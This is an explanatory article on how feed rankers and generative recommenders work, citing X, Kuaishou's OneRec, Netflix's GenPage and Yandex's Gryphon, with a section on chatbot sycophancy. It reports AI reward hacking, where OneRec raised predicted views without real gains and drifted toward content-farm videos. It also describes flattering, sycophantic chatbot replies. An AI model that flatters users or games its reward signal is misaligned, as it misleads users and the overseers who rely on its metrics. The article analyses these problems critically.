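# Generative recommender systems and the safety of sycophantic or engagement-maximising interfaces

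## What are recommender systems, engagement and sycophancy?

A recommender system is software that decides which items, such as films, products, songs, news stories or strangers' posts, to show a person based on what that person and others did before. Amazon launched the first widely known online recommender in the late 1990s and Netflix followed in 2000, but social media companies adopted the idea only in the 2010s, according to Arvind Narayanan's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (Knight First Amendment Institute). Recommenders now also have less obvious uses. On Instagram, as Meta's *Journey to 1000 models* (2025) explains, they help decide which comments surface in the feed, which notifications count as important and whom a user might tag in a post.

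A chatbot writes a reply, whereas a recommender picks from existing items, though this difference is shrinking as some recommenders begin to write headlines or whole items. Concerns about the two overlap because companies adjust both according to how people react to them. Critics say that feeds hold attention at the user's expense and that chatbots flatter. Both complaints depend on which reactions companies record and how they use them.

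### Collecting and scoring the posts

When someone opens a social media app, the platform may have billions of posts to choose from and has to fill the screen at once. Making a careful prediction for every post would take far too long, so the software works in stages, using fast, crude methods first and slower, more accurate ones on the posts that remain. Meta (2023) described four stages for Explore, the part of Instagram where people look for new things: retrieval, first-stage ranking, second-stage ranking and final reranking. Meta's *Instagram Explore AI system*, a public description that the company updated in June 2026, lists three stages, but the principle is the same.

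X (formerly Twitter) is the easiest large platform to follow in detail, because it publishes much of its code. Kumari's *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered* reports that in August 2026 X released the code that ranks and filters its main feed, along with the settings. X withheld the systems that predict whether a post breaks its rules, saying spammers could use them. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an unsigned blog post whose writer went through the release with AI help, traces one request from start to finish. That blog post is the only source for the counts of posts at each stage.

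X first gathers a few thousand candidate posts for the request. Some are recent posts by accounts the user follows, and the rest are posts by accounts the user doesn't follow, found with a machine-learned search. The search represents the user and every post as long lists of numbers, which can be pictured as points in a space, and picks posts whose points are close to the user's.

Next, to score each candidate, a ranking model estimates how the user would react to it. X's model makes about sixty predictions per post. Some are probabilities, such as the chance that the user will like, reply to, repost or report the post, or follow or mute its author. Others are amounts, such as how many seconds the user will spend looking at it. The model bases these predictions on past behaviour, roughly by working out how similar users reacted to similar posts. Users count as similar mainly if they engaged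 with the same things. The model can draw on a lot of data. According to a calculation in the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, someone who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years, and skips half the videos, leaves a record on more than half a million videos.

The predictions work in aggregate, but the model is usually wrong about any single post, in the sense that the user scrolls past it. According to the same essay, users engaged with under 1% of recommended posts on most platforms in 2023, and a little over 5% on TikTok.

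### The weighted score

Sixty predictions don't make an order. To get one, the software multiplies each prediction by a weight and adds up the results:

$$\text{score}(u,p)=\sum_a w_a\,P(a\mid u,p)$$

Here *u* is the user, *p* the post and *a* an action such as a like. *P* is the model's estimate, learned from data, of the chance that this user takes that action on this post, and *w* is the weight that people at the company choose for the action. Where the prediction is an amount, such as seconds of viewing, the amount replaces the chance.

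A small invented case shows how much hangs on that choice. Take two posts and only two actions, likes and replies.

| | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Score, weights 1 and 1 | Score, weights 1 and 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 10% | 1% | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| Post B | 4% | 5% | 0.09 | 0.54 |

With equal weights, post A ranks first. If a reply counts ten times as much as a like, post B ranks first by a wide margin, even though the posts, the user and the model's predictions are the same. The order flips once a reply is worth more than 1.5 likes. Post B might be a neighbour asking for a good plumber or an insult that people feel compelled to answer, and the weighted sum does not distinguish between the two.

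Weighting a reply ten times as heavily as a like is realistic. Business Today's *X reveals what makes posts go viral* lists the August 2026 weights as 0.5 for a like, 1 for a repost and 5 for a reply. The ratio was much higher when Twitter first published its weights in 2023. According to *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*, from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, a reply was then worth 27 retweets and a like half a retweet, so one reply was worth 54 likes. The insult in the example is also realistic. Bonk's (2026) *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats* reports on a study which found that X's algorithm favours ragebait, meaning posts written to make people angry.

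Some weights are negative. In August 2026, the weight was −234 for a predicted report and 0.5 for a predicted like. As JOPR explains, these weights multiply the predicted chances that a particular viewer will report or like a post, not the number of reports or likes it has received. Some readers divided 234 by 0.5 and wrongly concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. Reports are very rare, so their weight has to be large to matter. A 0.1% chance of a report subtracts 0.234 from the score, while a 10% chance of a like adds 0.05.

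Companies keep changing these weights. *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a reading of the published code by a user named Mick, reports that late in 2026 the weight on a like was 0.708, and the penalty for a predicted tap on "not interested" had grown from 43.2 in August to 55.72. Mick also found new labels for posts that fish for replies. X says such posts get no credit for predicted replies, though Mick could not confirm that the rule was already in force. People who post for a living learn what the weights favour, and the company then has to correct for that. Common Sense Media's *Recommendation Systems in Social Media* observes that the platforms share no framework for deciding which signals to track or how to trade them off.

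### The final order and the log

X's code adjusts the summed scores before it builds the feed. One prolific author the user likes could otherwise fill the screen, so the code lowers the score of each further post by the same author. The second post keeps 62.5% of its score, the third 43.75%, and so on down to a floor of 25%. Posts from accounts that the user doesn't follow keep 75%. (If Post B came from such an account, its 0.54 would drop to about 0.41, still ahead of A.) The code may also move one little-seen post by a small account up to around fifteenth place. Another step spreads out similar posts. The software then picks 50 posts, checks whether it may show them, and displays 35. It may also reorder posts so that advertisements appear next to suitable posts.

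As the user scrolls, the app logs what it showed, how long each post stayed on screen and what the user did. X uses the recent part of this history in its next search for candidate posts, although a refresh within three minutes can reuse the posts it scored last time. Engineers later train the next ranking model on such logs.

If the log shows that a user reacted to the first, third and sixth of ten posts, part of the reason may be that people pay more attention near the top of the screen. Engineers have to separate that effect from what the user likes. The log also contains no reactions to candidates that never reached the screen. One purpose of the lift for little-seen posts is to collect some of those reactions, because without such exploration a system would mostly gather evidence about things it already favoured.

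### Engagement, and how companies test a change

Engagement means recorded use of a product, such as clicks, replies, watch time and return visits. Companies have larger aims, such as advertising revenue, users who stay for years, and sometimes civic goals. But the Knight First Amendment Institute essay argues that these aims can't guide software choosing between two posts for one person at one moment, because nobody can trace that choice to its effect a year later. Software can record within seconds whether the person taps, and it can do this for every post. Companies therefore use engagement as a proxy for their larger aims. The proxy has some basis, since people who use a product a lot tend to come back and see more advertisements.

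Companies also use engagement to decide whether to change the system. Their standard tool is the A/B test, an experiment that assigns users at random to two versions of a product and compares what they do. Suppose engineers want to raise the weight on replies from 1 to 10. They give the new weight to a random 1% of users, leave another random 1% on the old one, and compare the groups after two weeks. Because users were assigned at random, a difference too big to be luck must come from the change.

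Such tests are necessary because nobody can determine the effect from the code alone. The code Twitter released in 2023 multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by two to four. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us* warns against concluding that their reach grew by the same factor. Reach depends on a feedback loop between how users respond and what the software does with those responses. It could grow by a factor of less than two or more than four, and only a company that had run the experiment would know.

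A company running an A/B test still has to choose how to measure success. Suppose the new reply weight produces 3% more replies and 1% more time in the app, but slightly fewer people say in a survey that their visit was worthwhile. Whether the change is an improvement depends on which of these results the company cares about. Companies often report success in terms of engagement and sales. When Meta (2026) announced a new model for ranking advertisements on Instagram, it reported 3% more conversions (purchases or other actions that an advertiser wants) and a 5% higher click-through rate among targeted users. Tests also tend to be short, and a two-week test won't show an effect that takes a year to build up.

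Satisfaction, unlike engagement, is what users say about the experience when they have a chance to reflect. Long-term benefit is whether they are better informed, healthier or closer to friends some months later. The three often rise and fall together, but not always. Someone who scrolls until two in the morning and regrets it the next day generates much more engagement than someone who finds the right repair video in ninety seconds, closes the app and fixes the tap.

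YouTube had a version of this problem early on. Until 2012 it ranked videos by how likely people were to click, and misleading thumbnails spread across the site, so it switched to expected watch time. This was a better measure, but it still measured use. Signals also differ in how deliberate they are. In 2023 Twitter's formula appeared to leave out how long people pause over a post, which the second Knight essay described as a good thing because people can't help staring at some things they would never choose to share. X's August 2026 weights include pause time, at 0.004 for each predicted second.

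Changes to the interface can also raise engagement without changing the ranking. Some of these changes are dark patterns, interface designs that steer users into choices they would not otherwise make. A familiar example is a subscription that takes one tap to start and six screens to cancel, with a large, bright button on every screen for keeping the plan. In an A/B test, this design would probably keep more subscribers than an honest cancellation page.

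### Chatbots and the approval of the moment

A chatbot starts as a language model that has learned from an enormous amount of writing to predict the next piece of text. That makes it fluent but not especially helpful, so developers train it further on human judgements. Usually, people read two answers to the same request and mark the better one. People couldn't do this for the millions of answers that training requires, so developers use these judgements to train a second model, the reward model, to predict how good people will judge a new answer to be. They then adjust the chatbot, over many rounds, towards answers that the reward model scores highly. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers can also use signals from ordinary users, such as a thumbs-up under a reply, and run A/B tests on two versions of a chatbot, as they would with two versions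 of a feed.

The reward model in RLHF and the ranking model in a feed both predict how a person will react. The feed uses this prediction to choose among existing posts, while RLHF uses it to train the language model that writes the responses.

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with, praise or validate the user more than the facts or the user's interests warrant. Suppose someone tells a chatbot that they have just quit their job to open a café, and asks for its opinion of their budget, which leaves out rent. A sycophantic reply would praise their courage and call the numbers solid. A kind reply that mentioned the missing rent would not be sycophantic, nor would agreeing with a user who is right.

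Developers can tune both feeds and chatbots on signals that people give in the moment, though some signals are cruder than others. A rater who compares two answers is at least asked about quality, unlike a person scrolling through a feed, and a careful rater with enough time might notice the missing rent. But the rater may be a paid stranger with no stake in the café, and the user who taps the thumbs-up has just heard good news about a decision they have already made. In both cases, the judgement enters the training data months before the first rent bill arrives.

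## How does generating a recommendation differ from ranking one?

A ranking model assigns a score to an item that already exists. A generative recommender produces the recommendation itself, piece by piece, much as a language model produces a sentence word by word. Its output may be the identifier of an existing film or video, which the app then shows. It may also be a new presentation of an existing item, such as a headline written for one user above an unchanged article, or a new item, such as a video or story that did not exist before the user opened the app.

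Most systems that engineers call generative recommenders produce identifiers, and both *Where Reasoning Matters* (2026) and *From Interests to Semantic IDs* (2026) define the term that way. *A Survey on Generative Recommendation* (Hou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses the term more loosely, for any recommender that uses a generative model at some stage, even if the model only generates training data. Some products fall between the categories. *OneBar* (2026) describes a model at Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, that writes a suggested search query to go under the video a person is watching. The query is new text, but it leads to items already on sale.

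A ranker needs a list of candidates to score, whereas a generator that produces item identifiers does not. The generator predicts the next identifier from the user's history, which is possible because engineers do not assign the identifiers at random.

### Identifiers that carry meaning

An ordinary item ID, such as 48,213,907, is arbitrary. Video 48,213,908 may be unrelated, so what a model learns about one ID doesn't help it with the next. A semantic ID instead represents an item as a short sequence of codes, built so that similar items share codes. Rajput, Mehta and colleagues combined semantic IDs with next-item generation in a system called TIGER, described in *Recommender Systems with Generative Retrieval* (2023).

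TIGER first turns each item into a vector, a list of numbers that describes it, by feeding the product's title, price, brand and category to a language model already trained on other text. It then approximates each vector by adding up entries from a few small tables, called codebooks. Here are two invented codebooks, for vectors with only two numbers.

| Code | First codebook | Second codebook |
|---|---|---|
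| 1 | (1, 0) | (0.3, 0) |
| 2 | (0, 1) | (0, 0.3) |
| 3 | (−1, 0) | (0, −0.3) |

Take an item with the vector (0.9, 0.3). The nearest entry in the first codebook is (1, 0), so the item's first code is 1. Subtracting that entry leaves (−0.1, 0.3), the part that the first code failed to capture. In the second codebook the nearest entry to this remainder is (0, 0.3), so the second code is 2, and the semantic ID is (1, 2). The two entries add up to (1, 0.3), which is close to the original vector, and a third codebook would bring the sum closer still. In general, if *r* is the remainder at level *d* and *e* stands for the entries of that level's codebook, the rule is

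$$c_d=\arg\min_k\lVert r_d-e_{d,k}\rVert,\qquad r_{d+1}=r_d-e_{d,c_d}$$

An item at (0.9, −0.3) would get the ID (1, 3). Its first code matches the earlier item's because the two are broadly alike, and its second differs because their details differ. Rajput and colleagues found a similar pattern in real codes when they built IDs for Amazon's beauty products with only four possible first codes. One first code covered most of the hair products, and another covered mainly make-up and skin care. The second code split these groups further.

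TIGER learns its codebooks by compressing each vector, looking up its codes, rebuilding the vector from the matching entries, and adjusting everything to make the copy more accurate. It uses three codebooks of 256 entries each, which allow almost 17 million combinations for catalogues of 10,000 to 20,000 products. Two products can still get the same codes. In the toy example, an item at (0.95, 0.35) would also get (1, 2). TIGER adds a further number to tell such items apart, giving (1, 2, 0) and (1, 2, 1).

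Replacing an item's full vector with the codes in a semantic ID loses some detail. *From Interests to Semantic IDs* cites a finding that an item's closest neighbours can change substantially as a result. But the codes are still very useful. When Rajput and colleagues tested a model on sports products, its top five guesses included the next product a person reviewed 2.6% of the time with semantic IDs, against 0.7% with random codes. A product that nobody has bought yet can also have a sensible ID once it has a written description, whereas a system built on arbitrary numbers needs clicks first.

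Ranking models benefit from semantic IDs too. According to *IDs That Mean Something* (2026), Google, Kuaishou and Meta have fed them into ordinary ranking models as one more input. So a company that uses semantic IDs may still be ranking recommendations rather than generating them.

### Predicting the next code

To train the generator, engineers write each user's history as one long string of codes. Somebody who looked at items (1, 2) and (1, 3) becomes the sequence 1, 2, 1, 3, and the model learns to predict the codes of whatever that person looked at next. It predicts the first code from the history, then the second code from the history and the first code, and so on. The probability of a whole ID of length *L* is the product of these steps:

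$$P(c_1,\dots,c_L\mid u)=\prod_{t=1}^{L}P(c_t\mid u,c_1,\dots,c_{t-1})$$

Always choosing the most probable next code can miss the most probable item. Suppose the model gives first code 1 a probability of 0.5, first code 2 a probability of 0.4 and first code 3 the remaining 0.1. If the best continuation after code 1 has a probability of 0.4, the complete ID has a probability of 0.20. If the best continuation after code 2 has a probability of 0.9, that ID has a probability of 0.36. Beam search addresses this by keeping several partial IDs at each step. With a beam of two, it drops code 3 at the start, extends codes 1 and 2, and finds the better ID. Production systems use much wider beams and so produce hundreds of items, already in order of probability.

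The model can also produce an ID that belongs to no item. The toy codebooks allow nine combinations, so if the shop stocks five products, at least four combinations match no product. TIGER's four-number IDs allow about 4.3 billion combinations, nearly all of them unused, yet only about 0.1% to 1.6% of its top-ten predictions were invalid. Rajput and colleagues suggest widening the beam and discarding the invalid IDs. *Exploration of Reinforcement Learning in Generative Recommendation Models* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses another method, which blocks every code that could not continue a valid ID. An invalid ID does not describe a new product, and the user never sees it.

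On Amazon reviews from 1996 to 2014, TIGER put the next beauty product in its top five 4.5% of the time, against 3.9% for the best earlier method. The relative gain was 5% for sports goods and 13% for toys. In a later comparison in *OneRec-Think* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), however, TIGER was practically level with an older method, SASRec, on beauty products and well behind it on toys. Results from deployed systems matter more, because old product reviews are a weak guide to what happens when a live feed changes.

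### One long record of actions

TIGER had only about 13 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The move to very large models came with HSTU, which researchers at Meta published in 2024. *Beyond the Flat Sequence* (2026) calls it the seminal work. Until then, large recommenders had combined many different modules and used the user's history as one of several inputs. HSTU replaces the modules with a stack of identical layers that process the user's actions in order. It is a variant of the Transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots.

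Finding candidates and ranking them then become the same kind of task. *Characterizing and Efficiently Accelerating Multimodal Generation Model Inference* (2024) explains that the model finds candidates by predicting the next item in the record, and ranks them by predicting what the user will do with each one. *Catalog-Native LLM* (2025) reports that HSTU grew to 1.5 trillion parameters and that its results improved in a regular way as it got bigger, following scaling laws like those of language models.

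HSTU is generative in the sense that it models the whole record of actions, as a language model models text, but it does not generate an ID code by code. A company can also keep its old pipeline and make one part of it much better by using a large model of this type. *Scaling Recommender Transformers to One Billion Parameters* (2025) describes a model that a music service uses to search for candidates, and whose output is also an input to later ranking models.

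### OneRec

Kuaishou went further and tried to replace the pipeline. According to the *OneRec Technical Report* (2025), over half of the computing resources behind its feed went to moving and storing data, and hundreds of competing goals influenced different stages of the system. OneRec is a single model that takes in a user's compressed history of up to 100,000 videos and generates a video's three codes. The codes draw on each video's caption, speech, on-screen text and images, and on which videos the same people tend to like. Two videos can therefore have similar codes partly because they have similar audiences.

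OneRec's training begins with next-code prediction on videos that users saw in the past. The old system chose those videos, so a model trained to imitate them will mostly reproduce that system's choices. A second stage therefore uses reinforcement learning, in which a reward model scores videos that OneRec itself generates.

The reward model predicts clicks, likes, comments, viewing and other reactions, and a further layer merges these predictions into one number called the P-Score. The P-Score can blend the reactions differently for different users, whereas X uses a weighted sum in which people fix the weight of a like or a reply for everyone. People still set how much each type of reaction counts while the reward model is learning, and the team adjusts these settings to make the score favour particular goals.

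For a random 1% of users in the training data, OneRec generates 512 videos each and the reward model scores them all. Each score *r* is then compared with the rest of its group:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Training makes videos with a positive *A* more likely and those with a negative *A* less likely. If three videos score 0.2, 0.3 and 0.7, the mean is 0.4, so only the third has a positive *A* and becomes more likely. No user watches these videos during this training.

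Training OneRec to make so many poor videos less likely also lowered the probabilities of valid IDs, until they were hard to distinguish from those of invalid ones. More than half of the IDs it produced then matched no video. The team added a second reward, for producing valid IDs, which raised the valid share to 95%.

Kuaishou then ran a one-week A/B test with 5% of traffic, in its main app and in a second app, Kuaishou Lite. One group of users got videos straight from the generator, and another got videos that the reward model had selected from the generator's suggestions. The table shows the change relative to the old multi-stage system.

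| | Kuaishou, generation only | Kuaishou, with selection | Lite, generation only | Lite, with selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| App stay time | +0.01% | +0.54% | +0.06% | +1.24% |
| Videos viewed | +1.98% | +2.52% | +2.40% | +3.39% |
| Likes | −2.00% | +2.43% | −2.64% | +1.49% |
| Follows | −2.88% | +3.24% | −2.75% | +2.28% |
| Comments | −1.56% | +5.27% | −2.23% | +3.20% |

The team counts a change of 0.1% in stay time as statistically significant, so by that measure pure generation roughly matched the old system. That is impressive for one model against a pipeline that engineers had tuned for years, and the team says it costs about a tenth as much to run. But likes, follows and comments all fell by between 1.5% and 3%. OneRec clearly beat the old ranking system only when it ended with a ranker of its own, a selection step in which a model scores existing videos and keeps the best.

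After the test, Kuaishou moved about a quarter of the requests in these feeds to OneRec. It also moved all requests in its local services business, where the team reports a 21% rise in the value of sales.

Later versions have built on this design. *OneMall* (2026) applies it to Kuaishou's shopping service. Liu and colleagues' OneRec-Think writes out reasoning about the user's interests before it produces the codes. Because reasoning is slow, the full model does it in advance and generates the first two codes, and a faster model adds the last one when the user opens the app. In a one-week test on 1.29% of traffic, stay time rose by 0.159%. *GEMs* (2026) reports gains from using a much longer history in a seven-day test. Because the control group already had a generative recommender, the test supports using longer histories but doesn't show whether generating beats ranking.

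### A whole page at Netflix

OneRec generates each video separately, so the only sequence it produces is the three codes of one ID. Netflix, however, has to arrange a homepage of rows such as "Continue Watching" or "Korean TV Shows", and the value of a row depends on what is around it. People who find a half-finished series at the top of the page tend to resume it and never look further down. *GenPage* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that generates the entire page in order, left to right and top to bottom, so that each choice takes account of everything already placed.

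GenPage doesn't use semantic IDs. Each title and each row has a single, unique code, and the model's vocabulary grows each day as Netflix adds titles. Having one code per title makes rules easy to enforce. If a row is for comedies, the software blocks the code of every title that isn't a comedy.

GenPage's model first learns to imitate past homepages that users responded well to. It then learns from users' behaviour to estimate the value of each possible next title or row. A show somebody watched in one night counts in its favour, while a film they gave up on after ten minutes counts against. To build the page, the software picks the highest-valued option for each position. To save time, it picks only the first few titles in a row one at a time, then fills the rest from a single round of scoring. Much of GenPage is therefore still scoring, but the scores depend on the page so far.

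In a 14-day A/B test, all five versions of GenPage beat the existing system on the core engagement metric that Netflix uses for launch decisions. The best one raised it by 0.24%, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.17% to 0.30%, and the page loaded with 20% less delay. The GenPage paper describes this as one of the largest gains from an algorithm in recent years, which suggests that companies have already tuned these products thoroughly. However, GenPage chose only from sets of titles and rows that the existing system had already selected as candidates, not from the whole catalogue.

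The mix of titles also shifted in unintended ways, for instance between films and series and between new and established titles. Wang and colleagues suspect that GenPage personalises more precisely and so exposes flaws in older components, such as the system that assigns rewards, but they have not yet established the cause.

Netflix has also trained a version with reinforcement learning, which scores the page as a whole. In offline trials, its pages became more varied even though the reward did not include variety. Users have not seen this version, and the paper acknowledges that the offline check is largely circular, because the reward model that scores the pages was also used to train the generator.

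### A simpler pipeline at Yandex

Simplicity is another argument for generating recommendations, besides engagement gains. *Gryphon* (Tikhonovich, Sorokin and colleagues, 2026) tested a generative recommender on a music service run by the Russian company Yandex, and the main result was a much simpler system.

Gryphon addresses a weakness of beam search, which ranks IDs rather than songs. Songs that share an ID therefore get the same probability. TIGER's extra number solves this for a fixed set of products, but Gryphon considers it impractical for a catalogue that constantly takes in new songs. An error at the first code can also give a good song a misleadingly low probability. Gryphon therefore uses beam search only to collect IDs. It then looks up all the songs with those IDs, discards the beam's probabilities, and scores each song individually. In an offline test on a week of listening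 records, the right song was among its top 1,000 in 85.5% of cases, compared with 82.5% for a generator without this step.

In the live service, Gryphon replaced more than 15 separate systems for finding candidates, along with a preliminary ranking stage. The final ranker stayed but received 1,000 songs per request instead of 3,000. In a seven-day test with 4% of users, total listening time rose by 0.25%, which was not statistically significant. Two secondary measures did change significantly, with the share of active users rising by 0.43% and the number of unfinished tracks falling by 1.3%.

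Yandex's 0.25% difference is almost exactly the size of Netflix's gain, but only Netflix's result was statistically significant. The Yandex test therefore doesn't show whether listening time rose slightly or stayed the same. Either outcome may be good enough for Yandex, since it gets to retire 15 systems.

### What changes and what stays

When one model replaces several stages, a single reward can influence which items appear at all, as well as their final order. Kuaishou saw this with viral content farms, accounts that mostly repost and recut other people's clips. Without extra filtering, its OneRec model showed significantly more of their videos than the old system had. The team responded by cutting the reward for such videos whenever their share went above a chosen level. Their exposure fell by 9.59%, while watch time and stay time held steady. This was much easier than fixing the old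 system, where engineers would have patched one stage and waited for problems at another. But the model had begun to favour the farms while it was training for engagement, and people at the company had to notice and object before it was corrected.

Training can also raise a generator's score from the reward model more than it improves recommendations for users. To find good settings, the OneRec team ran trials with a single reward, the predicted chance that a user views a video. Letting the model learn from its own latest suggestions, instead of those of an earlier version, raised the predicted figure by 5.61% but actual stay time by only 0.04%. The team attributes this to slight reward hacking, meaning that the model had learned to exploit flaws in the reward. In another of these trials, watch time rose by 5.73% over the old system while the number of videos people viewed fell by 15.49%.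 Most of that fall preceded reinforcement learning, but the team concludes more generally that longer viewing time doesn't prove the recommendations are good. With the broader P-Score as the reward, time and views both rose slightly.

OneRec, GenPage and Gryphon still choose from a fixed catalogue. They can choose badly, but they show only items that a person or company has already added to it. That would no longer be true of a system that also made the videos.

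The target has changed little either. Kuaishou's reward consists of clicks, likes, viewing and similar signals, and Yandex's main measure is listening time. Netflix is the closest to an exception, since it uses A/B tests to tune its rewards to reflect long-term satisfaction, but it still infers that satisfaction from what people play and abandon. Generating recommendations doesn't require rewards based on these signals. A reward can include anything a company can measure or predict, such as survey answers, and the OneRec team describes its own reward design as "still very rudimentary".

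## What happens when the recommender makes the content itself?

Some companies no longer rely only on a fixed catalogue. By late 2025 they had begun showing ordinary users pages that a model had written, and by mid-2026 they had also tried model-generated articles and videos.

### New text around existing items

*PushDualGen* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a small language model at Kuaishou that can choose a video to promote in a push notification and write the text to go with it. The model generates the video's semantic ID from a person's past activity, and can then write a short promotional text for that video. Unlike OneRec-Think, it generates the ID first, so the software can stop there to save time.

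Lin and colleagues present the notification copy as an optional explanation that helps engineers understand why the model picked a video, and they don't report that any user saw it. To choose a video, the live system condenses the model's top 20 IDs into one vector, adds this to the vector that represents the user, and searches for videos close to the result. The A/B test therefore shows how well the system chooses videos, not how people react to notifications that a model has written for them.

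The test ran for 14 days on 15% of Kuaishou's traffic, or about 150 million users. Half of them got notifications from PushDualGen and half from the existing multi-stage system.

| | Existing system | PushDualGen | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks on notifications | 82.04 million | 82.39 million | +0.43% |
| Daily active users | 414.89 million | 415.08 million | +0.05% |
| Effective play rate | 64.46% | 69.94% | +8.50% |
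| Dislike rate | 0.053% | 0.033% | −37.70% |

All four differences are statistically significant. The notifications drew only slightly more people into the app, but the videos seem to have suited them better once they had tapped. Dislikes fell by a large proportion, but only by 0.02 percentage points, because they were already rare. The 5.5-point rise in the effective play rate, which the team treats as a sign of satisfaction after the click, is more impressive. Videos from categories with under 1% of total exposure also reached more people.

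Google tested AI-generated headlines on journalists' articles in Discover, the news feed that many Android phones display beside the home screen. Pixel Envy's *Generative Clickbait, Brought to You by Google and Meta* quotes Sean Hollister, a journalist at The Verge, who found that the test reduced stories to headlines of four words or fewer. He wrote that many were misleading or inane, and that Google gave little sign that an AI had rewritten them. The articles are still the journalists' own work, so readers can discover a mismatch, but only if they open the article.

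### A page written for one question

A generative interface is a screen, page or tool that a model writes for one user or request. On 18 November 2025, Google began to offer such pages in its Gemini app and in AI Mode, the chatbot version of its search engine. Leviathan, Valevski and colleagues announced the launch in *Generative UI* (2025). At first, only paying subscribers in the United States could use the search version. In Google's example, a person is comparing two mortgages, and the model builds a working loan calculator inside the answer.

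To make a page, the model receives the user's question and long instructions on planning, design and common mistakes. It can search the web and generate images. It then writes the page's code, a few small programs fix common errors, and the user's browser displays the result. This often takes a minute or two. Showing the page while the model is still writing it cuts the wait by about half.

A longer paper under the same title, by Leviathan, Valevski and colleagues (2026), compares these pages with other ways of answering. The team took 100 prompts from LMArena, a public site where people compare chatbots, and excluded eight. Human raters compared finished answers in pairs, without having to wait for them to generate. They preferred the generated page to an ordinary formatted chatbot answer 82.8% of the time. When the alternative was a page built by professional web developers for the same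 prompt, raters preferred the generated page in 35.3% of comparisons and the developers' page in 50%, with no preference in the rest.

These figures show that people like the pages, but not that anyone learns more from an animated page on fractals than from four plain paragraphs, because the raters only gave their preferences and weren't tested. On the same prompts, the share of outputs with errors fell from 29% with an older model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, to zero with Gemini 3. The paper uses "errors" to mean faults such as broken code, and a page that runs perfectly can still contain a wrong date or formula.

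Software that assembles interfaces automatically is much older than language models. *Automating the Application of HCI Principles* (2026) describes earlier programs that built screens for different devices from an abstract description of the task, and treats language models as a less predictable continuation of that work. It also cites Kyungho Lee, who counts "synthesis-over-selection" among the defining features of generative interfaces. Recommender engineers are also trying to generate content instead of selecting it, but a recommender has to guess what the person wants, whereas Google's user has asked a question and can judge the page against it.

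### Advertisements made to fit an interest

The most complete attempt so far also comes from Kuaishou. In *Recommendation as Generation*, Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out that a recommender that picks from a catalogue can only offer an approximate match when no existing video fits a person's interest. Their system predicts the interest and makes a video to match. Kuaishou uses it for advertising.

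The system gives each existing video two sequences of codes, one for content, such as the product and topic, and one for creative style, such as rhythm and atmosphere. Two advertisements for the same brand of nappies, one calm and one frantic, would share content codes but have different creative codes. A generative recommender then predicts both sequences for a user from their profile and past behaviour. OneRec would use the predicted codes to look up an existing video, but this system uses them as a brief for a new one.

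A language model called the Instruction Model turns the brief and product details into a script that specifies scenes, camera movement, pacing and style. It learned to do this from existing videos paired with scripts written by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Three software agents then carry out the script. One plans the shots, another adds speech and music, and a third adds subtitles, effects and a call to action. All three use the same language model with different prompts, and they use separate video and audio generators to produce the footage and sound. They can revise their work at most twice.

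Cheng and colleagues illustrate the process with a woman aged 25 to 34 whose activity suggests an interest in baby care, household essentials and good value. The recommender predicts codes for those interests, and the agents produce an advertisement whose product and style match them.

The system also learns from what happens to its videos, using a reward with three ingredients. The main one is user feedback, which adds real clicks, likes, saves and purchases to the engagement that Kuaishou's ranking models predict. The predictions are there because real purchases are rare and arrive late, while a ranking model can score a video that nobody has watched. The other two ingredients, alignment with interests and video quality, work as minimum standards:

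$$R=R_{\text{feedback}}-\lambda_a\max(0,\tau_a-R_a)-\lambda_q\max(0,\tau_q-R_q)$$

*R*ₐ is the alignment score, *τ*ₐ is its minimum, and the terms with *q* do the same for quality. A video that falls short of a minimum loses points in proportion to the gap, and *λ* sets how heavy the penalty is. Training adjusts *λ* according to how far the system's outputs miss the minimums. Suppose the minimum for alignment is 0.8, its *λ* is 2, and three invented videos all meet the minimum for quality.

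| | Feedback | Alignment | Penalty | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video A | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Video B | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Video C | 0.45 | 0.95 | 0 | 0.45 |

Video B would get the most clicks and purchases, but its reward is lower than A's because it is too far from the predicted interest. Video C matches that interest best, but A still earns a higher reward because it also meets the minimum and gets more feedback. Once a video is good enough on the other two measures, only feedback can raise its reward.

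"Alignment" also has a narrow meaning in this formula. It measures how closely the script and finished video match the codes that the recommender predicted from recorded behaviour. Nobody asks the woman in the example whether she wants more advertisements for baby products, or whether the last one led her to buy something useful.

The predicted part of the feedback may also be unreliable. OneRec had already shown signs of reward hacking, and a system that makes its own videos can vary many more details, so it may find more ways to raise the ranking model's scores without pleasing viewers.

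### Personal, but not made for one person

Predicting a user's interest codes takes about a tenth of a second, but making the video takes about three minutes, which is too long for someone who is scrolling. Kuaishou therefore generates videos in the background and stores them under their codes. When a user's predicted codes match a stored video on both content and style, the system shows that video. If only the content matches, it still shows the stored video and queues the missing style for generation. If nothing matches, it shows the nearest available video and queues the new one.

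The person whose interest prompts a new video will probably see something else at that moment. Once the video exists, anyone with the same predicted codes may see it. Each video is personal only in the sense that it fits a narrow interest.

Kuaishou tested the system on its advertising platform, in an app with over 400 million daily users. The table shows the change in advertising revenue compared with an older ranking system and with the generative recommender Kuaishou already used.

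| | Against the older ranking system | Against the existing generative recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Existing generative recommender | +3.53% | – |
| Same recommender with the two sets of codes | +4.46% | +0.90% |
| Full system with generated videos | +5.46% | +1.87% |

Cheng and colleagues' results don't support their claim that the 1.87% gain comes directly from the generated videos. Almost half of it appeared when they changed the codes but still showed only existing videos. The rest, a little under 1%, appeared when they added both the generated videos and the new reward training, which also adjusts the recommender. The generated videos may well account for most of that remainder, but the test can't separate their effect from that of the training.

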